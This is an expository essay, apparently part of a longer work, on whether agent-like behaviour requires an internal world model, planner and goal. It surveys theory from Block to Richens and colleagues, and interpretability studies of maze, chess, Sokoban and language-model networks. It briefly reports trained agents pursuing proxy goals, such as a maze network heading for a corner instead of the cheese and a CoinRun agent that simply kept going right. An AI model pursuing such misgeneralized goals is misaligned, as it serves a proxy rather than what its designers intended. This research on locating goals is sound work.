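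The new machine recovers when we displace it, turns when we move the sugar, goes promptly round walls, and stays where it is when its store is full. It passes every test that the planner passes without ever working out a route.

The philosopher Ned Block described a talking version of this machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was attacking the idea, based on Alan Turing's test, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. In his example, programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. After each remark from a human judge, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins exactly like the current one and types the next line. Block thought this machine had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

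He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he called *psychologism*. The processing need not be human. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they talked and acted as we do but had a very different psychology.

Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the machine lacks intelligence, but argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processing. Our table also has a weakness that shows up in its behaviour. If we add a sixth row of squares to the board, the planner can still find routes, but the table has no entries for the new squares. However, somebody could always make a bigger table, and we can only run a finite number of tests.

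Whether the table machine has a goal depends on the account we use. It does by Wright's formula, since each move is in the table because it leads to the sugar. Woodfield would probably say it doesn't, because the machine registers where the sugar is but has nothing in it much like wanting sugar.

### Does agent-like behaviour need an agent?

*Agent structure problem* traces the current version of this question to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant, who asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. By agent-like architecture he meant something like a world model, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

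Garrabrant didn't think a giant table settled the question, because the only way to fill one in may be to use something that plans. A short program could print every possible table, including the one in question, but somebody would still have to pick it out. He therefore suggested looking for the agent in the program, in the history that produced it, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. He was inclined to count evolution as agent-like, so it could be the agent behind a wasp that always responds to the same stimulus in the same way. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the thermostat as an agent only together with its design process.

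This may keep the claim true, but it makes it less useful. If the agent that produced our table was a planner we have since dismantled, we can't infer from this what is inside the machine now crossing the board.

Alex Altair led a small team that worked on the question in early 2024. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, he suggests that an agent has three parts: a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of which results are better. He imagines running a large class of policies in a large class of environments and discarding every policy that performs too poorly overall. He then asks how much agent structure the remaining policies must have.

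Tables can pass this filter, so Altair also limits the length of a policy's description. If a machine can see ten things at each step, a table that covers every history of twenty steps needs a hundred billion billion rows, while a program that plans might fit on a few pages. The limit can't be too low, because no very short program does well at hard tasks. The environments also have to be varied, because a rule much simpler than planning can be enough for one kind of environment. For example, a machine can get out of a maze without loops by always staying against the left wall.

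Altair hopes to find a formula for the least agent structure a policy could have, given the policy's length, how long it has run and how close its performance is to ideal. He points out that this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of the terms are undefined. He would be equally excited by a disproof.

Defining "structure" may be the hardest part. A mover that follows numbers spread from the sugar, as on the five-cell strip, is a short program that can get around walls. The numbers reflect where the walls are, which squares are better and which way to go next. We could say this mover has all three of Altair's parts, but we couldn't remove one and leave the others.

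### What a competent agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about the first of these parts. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and an agent that can always see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, though perhaps not directly, and has at least two possible actions. The probability that an action leads to a particular next state depends only on the current state and the action, and it never changes.

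The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and responds with an action that it doesn't choose at random. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either immediately or eventually. We can also combine goals in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The *failure rate*, *δ*, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If *δ* is 0.1, the agent achieves each goal up to the given depth at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent would.

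The proof derives what the agent must know from its choices between goals. Suppose square C3 is icy, and we want to find the probability that an agent trying to go east from there arrives on D3. We tell it to make ten attempts, returning to C3 after each, and let it choose between the goals of arriving on D3 at most *r* times and arriving there more than *r* times. Its first move must show which goal it has chosen. The agent can't control the ice, so it should choose the goal it is more likely to achieve.

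If the true probability is 0.7, the mover has a 65 per cent chance of arriving more than six times in ten attempts, but only a 38 per cent chance of arriving more than seven times. So as we raise *r* from 0, an ideal agent switches goals when *r* reaches 7. An observer who sees this switch can conclude that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred attempts, a switch at 70 narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete world model.

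Agents that make mistakes don't switch at exactly the right point. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each recovered probability is still no more than

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

where *P* is the true probability. If *P* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for agents that can handle goals of depth 11, and 0.07 for depth 101. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one gives a maximum error of about 0.02 if it can do so at depth 10,001. But the agent may know little about rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the limit at depth 101 is nearly five times the probability itself.

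The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that we can't recover anything about the probabilities from the agent's policy, even if it always chooses the best action.

They also tested the method on agents in a small artificial environment with twenty states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of the environment and to less general agents.

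Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in 1970 that supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the controller always does the same thing in the same state. A controller that did the same thing in every state would also meet that condition.

### A world model is not yet a goal

The new theorem is much stronger, but it applies to tables too. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the policy alone, so it doesn't matter whether the policy comes from a planner or from a list. If a table gives a good enough action for every goal and history, an observer can extract the probabilities from it. The table would then contain a world model, in the sense of information one could use to predict the effects of actions, although the machine never predicts anything. *An Introduction to World Models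 for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", which is one reason to be careful with the term. Richens and colleagues say that their proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

The theorem also doesn't locate a goal in the system, because the observer has to supply one. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal, but this theorem takes the policy and the goal as given and recovers the model. Similarly, a taxi driver who can take us anywhere must know the city well, but we can't infer from this where she would like to go.

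The theorem also would not tell us how the AI in the last section will treat patients who take the new drug. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can handle every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous features causes the other. It would need that knowledge to cope when something external changes one of the features, as the drug changes blood pressure.

### Information that does nothing

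Researchers have also looked for goals inside neural networks. A network processes its input in layers of units, and the numbers these units produce are called *activations*. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen piece of information from the activations.

However, a system can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior. Suppose the scent-follower's battery loses a little charge with each step, and we always start it on A1 with a full battery. We could then measure the charge to work out how far the scent-follower is from the sugar. But if we swap in a half-empty battery, it takes the same path as before.

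To show that some activity causes the movement, we have to change the activity and see whether the movement changes. An activity that passes this test may still not be a goal. The planner's record of a wall affects its route, but the planner isn't trying to reach the wall. If we change its record of the sugar's position from E5 to A5, the planner heads for A5 from any starting square and goes round any walls on the way, so the record works as a target. But the planner still seeks sugar, only in the wrong place. Changing what it seeks would require a different edit, such as making it treat walls as it now treats sugar.

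### The cheese in the maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

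Mini and colleagues examined more than 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some square. Always guessing "cheese" would have predicted the network's choice 71.4 per cent of the time. They reached 82.4 per cent accuracy by using three distances, two from the square where the routes separated to the cheese and one from the cheese to the corner. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the length of the walk. In this respect it is a little like our scent-follower, which also responds to sugar on the other side of a wall.

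The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a sixteen-by-sixteen grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, the highest activations in eleven of these channels moved with it. They then replaced the activations in those eleven channels with activations from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the network's choices, mainly by representing where the cheese is.

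Changing just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, even past real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to the moves on the direct path to it. In mazes of thirteen by thirteen squares, the average score over all targets was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it.

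These results show that the network has an internal target that we can read and move. But in most of these edits, the network probably acted as if the cheese were in the new place. Mini and colleagues also calculated the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, and subtracted it as the network ran. The network then pursued the cheese much less often, but they found that this was often equivalent to preventing it from seeing the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. So these edits are closer to hiding or moving the cheese than to giving the network a different goal.

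One other edit comes closer to changing the goal. Mini and colleagues calculated a similar difference for the top right corner, by comparing each maze with a version whose path reached higher. Adding this difference made the network more likely to head for the corner. It even went all the way to the corner when it would normally have stopped short. Subtracting the difference didn't make the network avoid the corner, although we might have expected it to if the difference measured how strongly the corner attracted the network.

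### Moves that come later

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network can also play alone, by processing a position once and giving each legal move a probability. The network has fifteen layers and about 109 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training), according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). It handles each of the sixty-four squares separately, so researchers can examine or change the activity for one square.

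In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues asked whether a chess-playing network considers later moves before choosing the next one. In complicated positions, changing the network's activity for a square that mattered two turns later often made its choice of first move worse. A probe could usually identify the best later move from the network's activity. They concluded that some form of look-ahead plays an important part in these positions, but didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play.

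A move two turns ahead is a remote end in a modest sense, because the network already represents it and that representation affects the current move. But that later move is only a step toward winning. Nobody found a representation of checkmate in the network, and a network could learn to play well without one, as long as training had strengthened the moves that led to checkmate.

The puzzle game Sokoban depends even more on planning. A worker has to push boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network by trial and error to play it, without building in any planning procedure. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra time to process the board before its first move.

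Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans in this kind of network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Using probes, they could read from the network's activity which way the worker would later cross each square and which way a box would move from it. Changing the activity to represent a different route could make the worker take that route, so the plans were a cause of the moves.

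Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that a similar network often moved uselessly back and forth at the start of a puzzle, and did so less when it had extra processing time. In 2025, they went on to trace how the network forms its plans. Some channels represent directions, and the network extends a path one square at a time, both forward from a box and backward from its destination. When two paths compete, the one with stronger activity tends to survive.

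### Choosing the rhyme first

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme well before it reaches the end of a line, even though it writes only one word or part of a word at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns of activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" had already appeared before it wrote the first word of that line.

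When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green". The planned word influences the words before it, and if the planned word changes, the model writes a different line to reach the new one. This is much like Romeo, who can take different paths to a fixed end. It also supports Lewin's view of time, since the activity associated with the last word of the line exists before the word is written.

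The planned word works as a goal for the length of one line. The model wrote toward "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so at least in this case, the planned word guided the line more strongly than the rhyme it was supposed to serve. We could test the goal's persistence by inserting an awkward word halfway through the line and seeing whether the model still ends the line with "rabbit".

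### A language model crosses a grid

Arghal and colleagues, whose agent sometimes picked up a useless key, also looked inside the language model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B grids written in symbols, and it chose one step at a time after some written reasoning. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The model made ten runs on each of ten grids for each of the thirty combinations of size and wall density.

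On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes in open rooms but was right only 66.6 per cent of the time in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

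Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to predict what was on each square from the model's activity at the formatting markers that end the prompt, just before it began to reason. A simple linear probe correctly identified 39.1 per cent of squares on the eleven-by-eleven grids, while a more flexible one identified 75.7 per cent. Across all grid sizes, the flexible probe was about 70 per cent accurate.

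Overall accuracy is a crude measure here. The outer ring of each grid is always wall, and on an eleven-by-eleven grid it contains 40 of the 121 squares. A probe could identify those squares from the grid's size alone. The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence. The flexible probe usually marked the right squares, but also several of their neighbours. When Arghal and colleagues took only the most probable square, it was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. The model's activity therefore contained a rough map, with the walls less clear than the start and the goal.

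This map became harder to read once the model had finished reasoning, with accuracy falling from about 75 to 60 per cent. The next move became easier to read. A second kind of probe, which predicted the next ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Activity from before the reasoning was more useful for predicting sequences of five or more moves, although the probe got all of the first five right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is not a very demanding comparison because routes on a grid often run straight for several squares.

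The model's rough map might explain some of its mistakes. Suppose the goal is due east, but the map puts it one square too far north and shows an open route there. Going north would then be a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the map. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the map. They concluded that a substantial share of the failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

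That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. There are only four directions, and two are often equally good, so some wrong moves would be right on the decoded map by chance. In full mazes, where chance should help least, the figure was only 37.4 per cent. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves, but this also gives every move more chances to count as right.

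They also tested whether the activity caused the moves. They took pairs of seven-by-seven grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, where the model had chosen a different, correct move on each. They then copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, some of them at the markers where the probes had found the map. Copying every layer at once did change the move, though apparently only at the grid's symbols or just before the answer. The move stayed the same in all 144 checks where it should have.

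Copying every layer at the symbols of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and copying every layer just before the answer replaces a decision the model has already made. The successful edits therefore don't show where the goal is. The map at the markers may be like the charge in our scent-follower's battery, readable but unused, since the model still has access to the grid. Or other layers may hold copies of the same information, so that changing one isn't enough. Arghal and colleagues prefer this second explanation, which their results don't rule out.

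### Field, target or rules?

If a network stores its goal as a single target, editing that target should redirect it from any starting point. If it represents the goal as a field, each place should have its own value or direction, and changing one should affect only routes that pass nearby. If it has only local rules, there would be no target to edit, though we could still change its response to a particular situation.

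The planned rhyme is probably the closest to a single target, because changing the pattern for one word changes the whole line. The maze network has something similar for the cheese, but in many copies. Its tendency to go to the top right corner might come from another stored target, or from a rule to go up and right when no cheese is near. The CoinRun agent that passed through the end wall and kept going right seems to have had a rule like this.

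Sokoban networks are the systems most likely to contain a field. They represent a direction for each square along the planned routes, and part of each route spreads backward from the box's destination, as the numbers spread from the goal on the five-cell strip. Local rules produce this spread, so a network can have both rules and a field. The field mainly covers the planned routes and competing ones, whereas the numbers on the strip covered every cell. A worker knocked far off its route might therefore have to wait for the network to plan again.

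In the chess network, researchers have found representations of later moves but not of a final destination. GPT-OSS-20B had its goal written in the same place in the prompt before every step, so it may not have needed a stable internal copy.
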